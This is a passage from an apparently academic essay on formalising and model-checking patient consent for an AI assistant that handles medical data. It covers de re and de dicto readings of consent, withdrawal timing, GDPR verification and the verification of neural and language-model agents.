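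The debate about deception raises the same issue. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), holds that deceiving someone about any "deal-breaker", a feature that would have made them refuse, invalidates their consent. In one example, a homeowner who loathes chihuahuas agrees to look after a friend's dog because the friend says it is a Great Dane. On this view, if the hospital lied to Ada about the coordinator's other job, and the truth would have made her refuse, her consent is invalid however her agreement described the recipient.

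Critics disagree about where this goes wrong. Liberto argues that a deal-breaker alone can't be enough to undermine consent, because people who consent to a gamble may lose and wish they had refused. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, keep Dougherty's verdict about deception and sex but explain it by faulty disclosure. *Consent and Deception* defends the more lenient view that some deceptions are less serious than others and need not seriously undermine consent.

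Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, think the debate has focused too much on whether consent is valid and not enough on what it covers. They say the homeowner in the dog example gave valid consent to a Great Dane, but a chihuahua arrived. People can set explicit conditions on their consent, and social convention fills in the rest. By convention, a host who says "come in" to visitors at the front door isn't allowing them to return in the middle of the night and let themselves in. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, also gives context an important role, and argues that claims about consent involve a contrast with alternatives.

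Tilton and Ichikawa disagree with O'Neill about whether consenting to something means consenting to what it implies. Roughly, they think that someone who consents to a specific way of doing something has consented to doing it, so a person who lets visitors in to inspect the windows has consented to their coming in. But consenting to a visit doesn't mean consenting to every kind of visit. So to justify sending Ada's scan, the hospital has to show that her consent covers that particular act. It isn't enough that she agreed to something that truly describes it.

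Whether it is depends on how we should understand her agreement to "the trial coordinator". Suppose Ben is the coordinator now, and next week Cleo takes over while Ben continues to advise the insurer.

| What Ada agreed to | Covers sending to Ben this week? | To Ben next week? | To Cleo next week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben may have the scan (*de re*) | yes | yes | no |
| whoever is the trial coordinator may have it (*de dicto*) | yes | no | yes |
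| the trial coordinator may have it, unless that person works for her insurer | no | no | yes |

On either of the first two readings, the assistant may send the scan to Ben this week, even if it finds him by looking up "insurer's adviser". On the *de dicto* reading, the same lookup would pick the wrong recipient next week. Opacity therefore makes the lookup rule unsafe, but it doesn't by itself make this week's transfer a breach of consent.

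The transfer is a breach this week only if Ada's consent excludes people who work for her insurer. She never said so, but on Tilton and Ichikawa's account that exclusion could still apply if patients and hospitals generally take it for granted. Whether they do can't be determined from a model, so the designer has to find out and, if so, write the exclusion as a condition.

### Keeping the descriptions apart

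The simplest repair is to include next week in the model. If global states record who holds each job, the two descriptions of the recipient correspond to different sets of states, and an ordinary checker treats them differently. But adding states can change what agents know. The assistant may no longer know that Ben is the coordinator unless the modeller records this in its local state. This repair also doesn't help with the dental patient, because no additional state could separate his 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth from his 50 per cent chance of losing them.

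Separate labels can distinguish even descriptions that are necessarily equivalent. A modeller could give the assistant one Boolean variable for consent to "the trial coordinator" and another for consent to "the insurer's adviser", much as AJPF stores goals under different names. But the checker then treats the labels as unrelated. If Ada's consent to one thing should imply consent to another, someone has to write that rule, and also has to anticipate every description that will matter. *Guises and Perspectives* (2026) sketches a more structured version for intention. It stores "a" and "a because a" as separate templates, so intentions that always coincide are not interchangeable, but selected consequences still carry over.

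An awareness function, the list of statements that some logics use to limit explicit knowledge, can limit intentions too. Khaitovich and Özgün object that this can't explain the side-effect problem, because the dentist's patient is fully aware that the filling will hurt. They seem right about awareness, but their own formal technique is similar. Their completeness proof represents each decision problem as a set of basic statements, which they acknowledge resembles the sets used in awareness logics. The main difference is that their set contains what bears on the decision rather than what the agent has in mind.

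Quantified logics with non-rigid names can express the *de re* and *de dicto* readings as different formulas. A non-rigid name can refer to different people in different states, as "the trial coordinator" does. If C means "Ada consents that", the two readings are:

- *De re*: ∃x (x = coordinator ∧ C(the scan goes to x))
- *De dicto*: C(the scan goes to the coordinator)

In the *de re* formula the description is outside C and serves only to pick out Ben, so any other description of him would do. In the *de dicto* formula it is inside C, where it can refer to Cleo in some of the states that C considers. With only two candidates, a checker can replace the *de re* formula with

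(coordinator = Ben ∧ C(the scan goes to Ben)) ∨ (coordinator = Cleo ∧ C(the scan goes to Cleo))

This handles next week's change of coordinator. But if C still works on sets of states, it can't distinguish two descriptions that refer to the same person in every state of the model.

### Could a checker use the 2025 semantics?

Khaitovich and Özgün give axioms for their logic but no model-checking algorithm. Their definitions suggest one, although the following sketch is an inference from them and not a published result. To check Iα on a finite model, a program could:

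1. find the worlds from which every intention-accessible world makes α true, as it would for INTEND
2. list the basic statements in α, and keep only those worlds where all of them bear on the agent's decision problem

Each world needs one extra bit per basic statement to record whether that statement is relevant to the decision problem at that world. The m basic statements allow up to 2ᵐ different decision problems, but each world stores only one. On an explicit model, both steps take polynomial time.

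The program must carry out step 2 on the written formula, before converting it into a set or a BDD. In the one-world model, p and q have the same set, so the checker can determine only from their spelling that p bears on problem a and q does not. Premise 1 would then be false of this checker, because the checker would use both the set of states and the list of basic statements.

The published logic is too limited for many useful specifications. It has one agent and no belief operator. Only non-temporal statements can appear inside I, so a designer can't write that the assistant intends AF sent. A checker could treat AF α as bearing on a problem whenever α does, but the completeness proof does not cover that extension. The modeller also has to supply the intention relation and the decision problems, and neither is computationally grounded.

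Renaming I as C would not be enough to produce a logic of consent either. Iα requires α to be true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed, whereas Ada's consent allows the assistant to send the scan without requiring it to. The axioms for intention don't fit consent either. An agent cannot rationally intend both α and ¬α, but Ada can consent to the scan being sent and also to its not being sent. An agent that intends α and intends β also intends both together, but a patient can consent to either of two sedatives and refuse the combination.

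The families of sets in Cao's semantics are a better starting point for consent, if the designer drops BPICTL's axioms for intention. A family can contain the set for each sedative without containing the intersection of those sets. If the designer also adds a list of the basic statements raised in the hospital's request to Ada, the semantics could distinguish consent to "the trial coordinator" from consent to "the insurer's adviser", even in a model where Ben always holds both jobs.

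## Which conditions of consent can be written and checked

So far, a single bit, c, has stood for whether Ada's consent holds. A model checker can test any formula that contains c, but the result is useful only if c changes when her consent begins or ends. Philosophers disagree about when consent begins and ends. Most also think consent can be invalid even when someone has plainly given it, for example because the hospital lied.

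### A decision, a message or both

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes two intuitions about consent and a difficulty with each. The first is that consent is a mental act, a choice that the consenter makes. If it is purely mental, it is hard to see how a private event could change what someone else is entitled to do. The second is that consent is a communicative act, by which the consenter gives the consentee a power to do something. This makes it hard to account for mistakes, such as Ada ticking "yes" when she meant to tick "no".

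In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) defends the mental view. He argues that to consent to an act is to waive one's objection to it, and that words or gestures are only evidence that someone has done so.

Other philosophers also require communication, but disagree about how much. Some require uptake, meaning that the consentee understands the message. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, objects that this takes control away from the consenter, since a spam filter might catch an email granting permission. Others require only an attempt to communicate. Renzo thinks even this is too much, and gives the example of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't contact his son, but decides to let him have the money so that his son won't be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, but admits that some people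 will see it as forgiveness. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) defends the uptake requirement, on the ground that people who act without recognising the other person's consent violate a duty they owe to that person.

| Account | When Ada's consent begins | What represents it in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | when she decides | a new bit for her decision, which can change without any notice |
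| Attempted communication | when she decides and sends a notice | c |
| Uptake | when the assistant has also received the notice | c and r both being 1, where r is the assistant's record |

The four-state model treats deciding and sending a notice as a single action, so it can't represent someone who ticks the wrong box or changes their mind without telling anyone. A modeller who accepts the view that consent is a mental state has to make deciding and sending separate actions.

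### Wrongdoing and culpability

Singh reports that Alexander defines wrongdoing as causing harm by acting without the required mental consent, and culpability as acting without believing that the consent exists.

To express this for the assistant, the modeller needs a bit for its choice, because formulas describe states and not actions. Let "send" be 1 in any state from which the assistant sends the scan in the coming round. This bit is part of the assistant's local state. With B for belief, two formulas rule out the two faults:

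- No wrongdoing: AG(send → c)
- No culpability: AG(send → B_assistant c)

If r = 1 counts as the belief that Ada consents, there are four cases:

| Ada consents (c) | Record shows consent (r) | Wrongdoing if the assistant sends? | Culpability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |

"Culpability" here describes only what is in the program's memory. Whether anyone deserves blame, and whether that is the designer or the hospital, is a separate question.

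The accounts of consent disagree about the third case, where Ada has consented but the assistant has no record of it. On Alexander's account, the assistant does not wrong her by sending the scan. Renzo would call her consent defective, because the assistant was not sensitive to her state of mind, and thinks this can create a duty to apologise or explain. According to *Consent, uptake, and wronging*, sending the scan would wrong her.

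A checker can test for wrongdoing without a knowledge operator. AG(send → c) and AG(send → K_assistant c) are equivalent because, as before, an assistant that can send from a local state where it doesn't know that Ada consents can also send without her consent.

The test for culpability is much easier to pass. A program that sets r to 1 at the start and never changes it would satisfy AG(send → B_assistant c). A designer should therefore also check that r becomes 1 only when a notice granting consent arrives.

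### Singh's nine criteria as formulas

Singh lists nine criteria for consent and groups them under three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to communication. Visibility and free will concern consent as a social act. Truth, capacity, cognition and attention concern the consenter's state of mind. Statutes, power and honesty concern the social setting. Singh gives no formulas and treats verification as an open challenge, so the formulas in the table are suggestions, not published results. In them, "grant" is true while Ada is giving consent, and "asked" is true while the hospital is waiting for her answer.

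| Criterion | Closest formula | Operators | What the model must contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility: consent is a communication | AG(grant → notice) | time | her decision and her notice, as separate facts | checkable |
| Free will: nobody coerces her | AG(asked → ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩G(¬c ∧ ¬penalty)) | strategy | every penalty that others could impose | checkable, assuming the list of penalties is complete |
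| Truth: her beliefs are true and complete | AG(grant → (K_Ada p ∨ K_Ada ¬p)) for each relevant fact p | time, knowledge | the relevant facts, and what she has learnt | checkable, assuming the list is complete and she draws the right conclusions |
| Capacity: she is mentally fit | AG(grant → assessed_fit) | time | the result of an assessment | not expressible, apart from the result |
| Cognition: she believes and intends what she is agreeing to | AG(grant → (B_Ada q ∧ INTEND_Ada q)), where q is "the assistant may send the scan" | time, belief, intention | her beliefs and intentions | checkable, assuming the modeller has described her mind correctly |
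| Attention: she exercises her mental faculties | AG(grant → form_opened) | time | a log of what she did with the form | not expressible, apart from the log |
| Statutes: she meets legal conditions such as a minimum age | AG(grant → age ≥ 18) | time | the facts to which the law refers | checkable |
| Power: the consentee does not subjugate her | AG(asked → ¬⟨⟨hospital⟩⟩F harm) | strategy | everything the hospital could do to her | not expressible |
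| Honesty: the consentee does not mislead her | AG(hospital_asserts_p → B_hospital p) | time, belief | the hospital's statements and beliefs | checkable, assuming that misleading her means asserting what it does not believe |

The formula for free will is true if, whenever the hospital asks, Ada has a way to keep refusing without penalty, whatever anyone else does. If the clinic can postpone her next appointment after she refuses, and the modeller counts this as a penalty, the formula is false even if the clinic would never do it. If the designer removes that option, the formula becomes true.

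*MCMAS* can also restrict the check to strategies that don't rely on guessing. Suppose the form has two buttons marked "decline", and one of them also cancels the appointment. Ada can refuse safely under the ordinary check, because one button is safe, but not under the restricted check, because she can't tell which one it is.

But clinics also postpone appointments when a doctor is ill, and that would also be a penalty under the formula. The condition should require instead that refusing makes no difference to her care. This requirement compares runs and has the same form as secrecy. If two runs agree on everything that may properly affect her care, then her care must be the same in both, whatever answer she gave. HyperLTL can express this requirement, and one way to satisfy it is to hide her answer from the staff who schedule appointments.

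Neither version covers pressure that comes from a person's circumstances. Singh asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone who is desperate. If the trial is Ada's only hope of treatment, she may not feel free to refuse, even though nobody would penalise her for refusing.

The formula for truth is more informative when it fails than when it holds. Let p be "the trial coordinator advises my insurer". If no notice mentions this, Ada cannot distinguish some reachable states where p is true from others where it is false, so the formula fails. But if the fact is on page 38 of a 40-page form and Ada's local state includes the whole form, the formula holds whether or not she read that far. Singh criticises the doctrine of notice and choice, which holds that it is enough to disclose what will happen to people's data and ask them to agree. Singh's objection is that people are poorly equipped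 to work out how others might combine and analyse the data. A check based on K_Ada could approve forms with this fault.

Capacity and attention can appear in a formula only as labels that someone else has assigned. A checker can confirm that Ada's consent never counts without an assessment of her capacity, but not that the assessor was right. A rule that the form must stay open for a minute doesn't show that she was reading it.

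Cognition is difficult for a different reason. The formula contains the right operators, but AJPF cannot inspect Ada's goals as it can a program's, so the modeller has to stipulate her beliefs and intentions. The modeller also has to decide whether "the trial coordinator" and "the insurer's adviser" count as different descriptions of what she agreed to.

The formula for power is too strict, because a hospital that is treating Ada can almost always harm her, and so the formula would fail for nearly every patient. It is also too lenient, because it would hold if the modeller removed all the hospital's harmful actions, even though Ada might still agree to whatever her doctor suggested.

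An honesty condition that requires the hospital to assert only what it believes does not rule out misleading by omission. For example, "The scan will go to the trial coordinator" is true but leaves out the coordinator's other job. A stricter formula, AG((grant ∧ K_hospital p) → K_Ada p), requires Ada to know every relevant fact that the hospital knows. This formula catches omissions, but it also fails when the hospital forgets to mention a detail in good faith. Distinguishing that from deliberate concealment requires an intention operator.

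### Sending when the last notice grants consent

Suppose that the assistant's policy allows it to send the scan whenever the last notice it received grants consent. A checker can refute AG(send → c) with this run, where states are written (c, r) as before:

| Round | Ada | Channel | Assistant | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grants | holds | waits | (1, 0) |
| 2 | waits | delivers the grant | waits | (1, 1) |
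| 3 | withdraws | holds | waits | (0, 1) |
| 4 | waits | delivers the withdrawal | sends | (0, 0) |

The scan goes out in round 4 without Ada's consent. The channel delivers her notice at the first opportunity, but by then the assistant has already chosen its action for that round. A more reliable channel therefore doesn't fix the policy unless it also removes the delay. This is wrongdoing without culpability because AG(send → B_assistant c) is true, meaning that the assistant believes c whenever it sends.

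One repair is to have the assistant ask Ada, before sending, whether she still consents. She can confirm only if c = 1, and confirming sets a lock that prevents her from withdrawing consent. The assistant sends only after her confirmation arrives, and the lock lasts until the end of the sending round. While the lock is on, c can't change, like the bit in the bit transmission protocol, so an old confirmation is still accurate and AG(send → c) is now true.

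The lock also limits Ada's ability to withdraw. Under the original policy, AG(c → EX ¬c) is true, so she can withdraw at any moment when her consent stands. With the lock, the formula is false, and if the channel never delivers her confirmation, she may be unable to withdraw at all. A time limit on the lock would help, but Ada and the assistant would then need clocks that agree, so that the assistant doesn't send after the lock has expired.

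This could affect whether her consent is valid in the first place. *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls easy withdrawal a necessary element of valid consent under European law. It argues that a working withdrawal button may not be enough, because it must also be possible to meaningfully stop the processing. A lock of a few seconds seems unlikely to matter much, but a formula can't determine how long is too long.

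Whether the lock works also depends on what consent is. Although the lock can disable a button, it can't stop Ada from changing her mind. If c represents her decision, as on the mental view, c can become 0 while the lock is on, and AG(send → c) is false again. On that view, no protocol with any delay between Ada's decision and the assistant's action can guarantee that the scan never goes out without her consent.

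The other repair is a rule that withdrawal takes effect on receipt. Under this rule, Ada's consent is still in force at (0, 1), because her notice hasn't arrived. The assistant sends only when r = 1, and consent is now in force in both states where r = 1, so AG(send → in_force) is true.

However, the assistant's program and every run of the system, including the one in the table, are unchanged. The scan still goes out after Ada has sent her withdrawal. Only the labelling has changed, and it now counts (0, 1) as a state with consent. Wrongdoing without culpability is now impossible by definition, because consent is in force whenever the record shows it.

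| | Original policy | Lock | Effect on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "the assistant sends only while consent is in force" true? | no | yes | yes |
| Can the scan go out after Ada has sent a withdrawal? | yes | no | yes |
| Can she withdraw at any moment? | yes | not while the lock is on | she can send a notice at any moment, but it takes effect later |

The rule about receipt has some support. Renzo argues that consent also serves the consentee's interests, by giving people a fair opportunity to avoid becoming wrongdoers, and nobody can act on a withdrawal they haven't heard about. But the uptake requirement concerns how a permission begins, and it doesn't follow that ending one also requires uptake. Renzo's objection about the spam filter also seems at least as strong for withdrawal, since under the rule a hospital could keep Ada's consent in force by never opening her messages. A designer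 who adopts the rule should therefore also require withdrawals to arrive within a fixed number of rounds. The simple channel violates that requirement because it can hold a notice forever.

### Withdrawing and sending in the same round

If Ada withdraws at (1, 1) in the same round that the assistant sends, her consent stands at the start of the round but not at the end. AG(send → c) requires consent only at the start, so it permits this. If the modeller instead recorded the sending in the next state, with a bit called "just_sent", AG(just_sent → c) would be false.

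Immediate delivery doesn't remove the problem, because Ada and the assistant still choose their actions simultaneously. A designer who wants consent to last for the whole round can require

AG(send → (c ∧ AX c))

This is false with immediate delivery, since Ada is always free to withdraw, but true with the lock, which lasts until the end of the round.

The same question arises if time is divided into shorter rounds. If sending takes several rounds, Ada may withdraw after the scan leaves the hospital but before it reaches the coordinator. Someone has to decide whether the scan's departure or its arrival matters before the formula has a definite meaning.

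### Assuming that everyone follows the rules

The assistant wrongly sent the scan because the channel was slow. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot show how to state what would be true if some part of a system worked correctly. They label an agent's local state green if the agent's specification allows it and red if it doesn't, and they colour the environment's states too. The formula Oᵢ φ means that φ is true in every global state where agent i's local state is green.

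If a faulty assistant sometimes sends when r = 0, and the modeller colours that local state red, then O_assistant(send → r) is true, because the assistant never sends without a record of consent while it is working correctly. But O_assistant(send → c) is false. The colour depends only on the local state, which is the same at (0, 1) and (1, 1), so sending is green at both or neither. Red local states can therefore represent ignoring the record, but not the wrongdoing in round 4. Lomuscio and Sergot also allow a set of green global states, which a modeller could use to exclude sending at (0, 1).

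They warn against reading Oᵢ φ as "it is obligatory for agent i that φ", and Ada's case shows why. Oᵢ K_assistant c implies Oᵢ c, because nobody can know something false. If O meant "ought", then "the assistant ought to know that Ada consents" would imply that Ada ought to consent. On their reading, the inference is harmless, because it means only that if the assistant knows in every green state that Ada consents, then she consents in every green state.

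The framework also covers what an agent knows on the assumption that another agent is working correctly, which here means ignoring the other agent's red states. The channel's state is red whenever it holds an undelivered notice. When r = 1, the remaining states all have c = 1, so the assistant knows that Ada consents, on the assumption that the channel is up to date. This conditional knowledge holds even at (0, 1), where Ada does not consent, because what an agent knows under an assumption can be false when the assumption is false.

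A rule that lets the assistant send only if it has this kind of knowledge would therefore not protect Ada from a late notice. But the rule could support an excuse, since the assistant's information would have been sufficient if the channel had worked. This kind of knowledge is a better test than belief alone, because an assistant whose record was always 1 would fail it.

Lomuscio and Sergot also suggest adding a controller. In the bit transmission protocol with false acknowledgements, a third agent watches the channel and blocks the false ones. The sender can then rely on an acknowledgement, assuming that the controller works. A controller could protect Ada in the same way only if it learnt of her withdrawals without delay. Otherwise it would let the scan through for the same reason the assistant sent it, not knowing that she had withdrawn consent.

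### Consent to reading and consent to knowing

Ada may also want to control what people find out, which involves more than controlling what they read. Suppose she refuses to let the trial coordinator see her diagnosis, but the coordinator can see that she has an appointment at a clinic that treats only one disease. A rule against opening the diagnosis is then useless. The requirement she wants is

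AG(refused → ¬K_coordinator diagnosis)

Koleini and colleagues checked a formula of this kind for their conference reviewing system. The formula states that when all papers have reviewers and Bob is reviewing Alice's, Alice does not know that he is. Their tool, which uses MCMAS, found that the formula is false and returned the sequence of actions that lets Alice infer that Bob is her reviewer.

Koleini and colleagues model changing permissions by giving each agent two bits for every fact in the policy. One records whether the agent may currently read the fact. The other is the agent's copy, which matches the fact while the agent has permission and keeps its last value afterwards. Withdrawing permission therefore doesn't erase what the agent has read. If Ada lets the coordinator see her scan and then withdraws permission, the coordinator still has an accurate copy, because the scan doesn't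 change.

Checking the formula on the full model took almost two hours and needed 180 BDD variables. It took two and a half minutes and at most 80 variables with a method that hides most of the variables, then restores some whenever the smaller model produces a counterexample that is impossible in the full one. The method is fully automatic for formulas that require agents to know things. If a formula requires agents not to know things, as most privacy requirements do, it may hold in the smaller model but fail in the full one, so the user has to help choose which variables to restore.

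### Consent under data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, Pardo and Le Métayer (2024) applied a model checker to part of this requirement. They expressed people's preferences and companies' commitments in PILOT, a language for writing policies that cover the type of data, the recipient, the purposes, the time limit and any transfers to third parties. A person's device releases data only if the company's policy is at least as restrictive as the person's own.

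They checked two requirements using TLA⁺, a specification language with its own model checker:

- The policy under which a company holds someone's data always complies with that person's policy.
- Before a company receives someone's data, that person has received a policy from the company.

Both are true in their model. They also showed that two more detailed designs implement it correctly, one for cookie banners and one for a shopping centre that tracks visitors' phones by Bluetooth. The phones can't negotiate with the tracking devices, so they download the policies in advance from a public repository.

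The checks took less than ten seconds, but the model had only one person, one item of data, two companies and three policies. Larger models ran into state explosion. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture that they would give the same results, partly because consent to the use of one item doesn't affect another.

For informed consent, they require that the person has received a policy, but not that the person has understood it. They present this as a necessary condition. It resembles the formula for truth, but with an even weaker test in place of K_Ada.

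The model also has no event for withdrawing consent. Its three events are requesting data, sending it and transferring it to another company. If a modeller added an event that let Ada tighten her policy, the compliance requirement could immediately become false for data a company already held.

Whether withdrawal covers data already collected is a separate choice. Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022), in *Consent verification monitoring*, distinguish retroactive withdrawal, which ends access to data collected earlier, from non-retroactive withdrawal, which affects only data collected later. The hospital already had Ada's scan when she withdrew, so non-retroactive withdrawal would not stop the assistant from sending it, even after her notice arrived. The run that refuted the policy would then not be a violation.

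Robol and colleagues read the GDPR as allowing organisations to use non-retroactive withdrawal. This reading is open to question, because the regulation says that withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which is different from allowing new uses of data collected before the withdrawal. They themselves say that organisations must quickly halt processing after a withdrawal. A modeller has to decide whether withdrawal is retroactive before writing the formula, because AG(send → c) assumes it is.

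Small differences in timing can also change the meaning of a legal formula without anyone noticing. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) examines a published formula for the rule that a company must be able to demonstrate consent. Legal experts had validated the formula, but it imposed the duty only when the person consented at the same moment as the company processed the data. The corrected version refers to consent given previously. That works for a duty to keep evidence, but it would be wrong as a condition for sending Ada's scan, because it would still be met if someone consented last week and withdrew yesterday.

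Other conditions concern the form that people fill in. These are easier to check because a program can examine the form without modelling anyone's mind. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) uses logical rules to find violations in web forms. The rules test, for example, whether the form states a purpose, identifies the company and mentions the right to withdraw, and whether any box is ticked in advance. A single checkbox for both receiving emails and sharing data with third parties breaks a rule because it combines two purposes.

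A correct check of the coded rules does not show that they are the right rules. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. Its designers had marked turning on the lights as slightly bad, and its ethical rules forbade using anything bad as a means to something good. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the rules also forbade evacuating them. Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve such a model would have missed this problem.

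They therefore recommend checking particular scenarios as well as whether the program follows its rules. In one such scenario, Ada withdraws consent just before her assistant sends the scan. If the hospital and its patients disagree about whether the assistant may still send it, they disagree about the rule for withdrawal, which checking AG(send → in_force) would not have revealed.

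## From a verified model to a running AI agent

Suppose a model checker confirms AG(send → c) for the hospital's assistant, because the designers added the lock that stops Ada from withdrawing while the scan goes out. The hospital would like to conclude that its actual assistant never sends her scan without her consent. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model satisfies the formula.
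2. Everything the deployed assistant can do in its real surroundings is among the runs of the model.
3. "Ada consents" and "the assistant sends the scan" are true in the model exactly when they are true in the world. If the formula mentions intention, the same goes for "the assistant intends".

The checker establishes only premise 1.

### How each premise can fail

Even premise 1 may cover less than it seems to. A check limited to ten steps supports the formula only for those ten steps. A formula can also be true just because its condition never arises, as with the formula about the robot that never believed there was beer.

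Premise 2 fails if the real system has a run that the model leaves out. For example, a real mail server can deliver the same message twice. The second copy of Ada's confirmation could arrive after the lock has ended and she has withdrawn, and the assistant would then send the scan again.

Premise 2 isn't enough for some formulas. If every real run is in the model and AG(send → c) is true there, it is also true in the real system, because removing runs can't make it false. But AG(c → EX ¬c), which says that Ada can always withdraw, also requires the real system to include the runs in which she does. If the "withdraw" button is broken, the formula is true in the model and false in the hospital. Secrecy formulas can fail in the same way, since agents know more when fewer runs are possible. A model in which a clinic treats several diseases may satisfy "the coordinator never knows the diagnosis",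 but if the real clinic treats only one, the coordinator does know it.

Premise 3 concerns the labels. Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which failed to evacuate people during a fire, shows how much can depend on them. The model gives "the lights are on" a value of −1, to represent the resources used, and "people are safe" a value of 10. The modellers wrote its intention relation by hand, as a list of actions and their intended consequences. Dennis and Fisher explain the relation with the example that turning on the lights is intended to let people see. The model lists only the intention that the lights be on, and nothing about the house determines which entry is right.

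Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to a separate consequence, the use of resources, which follows from the lights being on but doesn't help anyone to leave. With only that change in labels, the rule against using bad means would no longer forbid the evacuation.

### BDI programs

For an agent written in a BDI language, AJPF removes much of the doubt about premise 2, because it checks the agent's own program. It does not check the perception software that supplies the agent's beliefs.

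*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation near steel drums. A BDI program chooses the next waypoint, using beliefs formed from sensor data that other software has processed. The design uses neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as classifying images. AJPF could prove that the rover never drives towards anything it believes to be an obstacle. But if the image classifier misses a drum, the program has no belief about it, so the rover could hit the drum without violating the proven property.

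A modeller can avoid guessing what the perception software will report by letting the model's environment report anything. Dennis and Fisher did this for a program that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third. For each law and each pair of tasks, the environment could report that either task was better or that neither was. AJPF searched every combination of these reports for two and three tasks, and proved that the program chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

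The same approach would let Ada's notices arrive in any order, twice or never. A proof would then cover every fault in the channel, but only for formulas about the assistant's own data, such as "it never sends while its record shows no consent".

### Neural-network controllers

A neural-network controller contains only numerical weights, with no plans or goals to read. A verifier can still use exactly the weights that the deployed agent uses.

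In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues study agents controlled by feed-forward networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Each unit can be represented in a solver by a few linear inequalities and a binary variable for which case applies. To check whether a bad event can happen within k steps, the verifier links k copies of the network and its environment, then uses the solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints and include the bad event. Any such values describe a counterexample, and if none exist, the agent is safe for k steps.

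For a version of CTL that looks at most k steps ahead, verification is PSPACE-hard and belongs to coNEXPTIME, a class that allows exponentially long counterexamples. Without the limit k, even whether the system can reach a given kind of state is undecidable. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units had to cross a frozen lake. The verifier proved that the network avoided the holes for up to ten steps, but found that it could not guarantee reaching the goal. Another test used an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units.

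The same group also studied hybrid agents in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues). In these agents, a neural network handles perception and ordinary control logic chooses the action. The properties to be checked are written in a bounded form of ATL. An assistant could have this structure, with a network that classifies Ada's messages as granting or withdrawing consent and a fixed rule that decides whether to send.

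Recurrent networks are harder to check because they carry a memory, called the hidden state, from step to step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first method that can prove properties of such agents over runs of unlimited length. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this to several agents and to all of linear temporal logic. One of its techniques looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves. If a property holds in every state of the set, it holds at every step of every run. The search can fail, and the result is then "unknown".

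They tested the method on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory and stopped any run after 10,000 seconds:

| Task | Recurrent layers | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| balance a pole on a cart | two of 16 units | the pole stays within a given angle forever | proved for four different angles, in 12 seconds or less each |
| the same | one of 32 units | the same | no answer within the time limit for two of the four angles |
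| land a spacecraft | two of 32 units | the craft's tilt is within a given angle at step 10 | 396 to 553 seconds |
| cover landmarks without colliding | two of 8 units in each of two or four agents | the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one | time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps |

A method from 2019 ran out of time at step 6 on the landing task, so progress has been substantial. But a recurrent network with two layers of 32 units has only a few thousand weights, while large language models have billions.

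Premise 2 still depends on the environment. The physics of the pole and the spacecraft involves trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof applies to the original equations only if the approximations allow for their own error.

Premise 3 is less of a problem in these tests because the formulas are about quantities like the angle of a pole, which can be measured in a way that Ada's consent can't. The formulas also leave out the networks' hidden states. Hosseini and colleagues say these would be trivial to include, but a formula about hidden states would still need a rule for reading knowledge or intention from them. To judge whether a network intends something, a designer would have to rely on behavioural evidence such as Cano Córdoba's intention quotient.

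### What a language-model agent knows and intends

An agent built on a language model usually consists of the model and a program around it. At each step, the program gives the model text, which can include instructions, earlier messages and documents retrieved from memory. The model returns text that may include tool calls. These are structured requests, such as "send file 17 to this address", that the program can carry out.

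For knowledge, the natural choice of local state is the whole text that the language model receives. That text and the fixed weights determine the next output, apart from random sampling. Internal activations add no information because the language model computes them from the same text. With this local state, the assistant knows that Ada has withdrawn if her message appears anywhere in its input and the rest of the formal model is accurate. But it may still ignore her message if it is buried in 200 pages of text.

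Intention has no equally natural counterpart. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. Seventeen of the systems it lists represent intentions, ten as vectors of numbers, five in ordinary language and two as probabilities. Some of these systems represent other agents' intentions, either alongside the agent's own or instead of them. Agiollo and Omicini conclude that the representations are mostly implicit, so nobody can validate an agent's intentions. They found 62 papers on planning but only three on filtering, the step in which a BDI agent decides which desires to adopt as intentions. They hope future systems will use language models to write intentions in a symbolic form that a program can verify.

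Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes a direct translation, in which an agent's intentions are its active plans, queued tool calls and workflows. Internal activations are another candidate:

| Candidate | The assistant intends to send the scan if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan text | its written plan includes sending the scan | the model's next tool call may not follow the plan |
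| Queued tool calls | a call that sends the scan is waiting to run | an agent can be working towards sending long before it queues the call |
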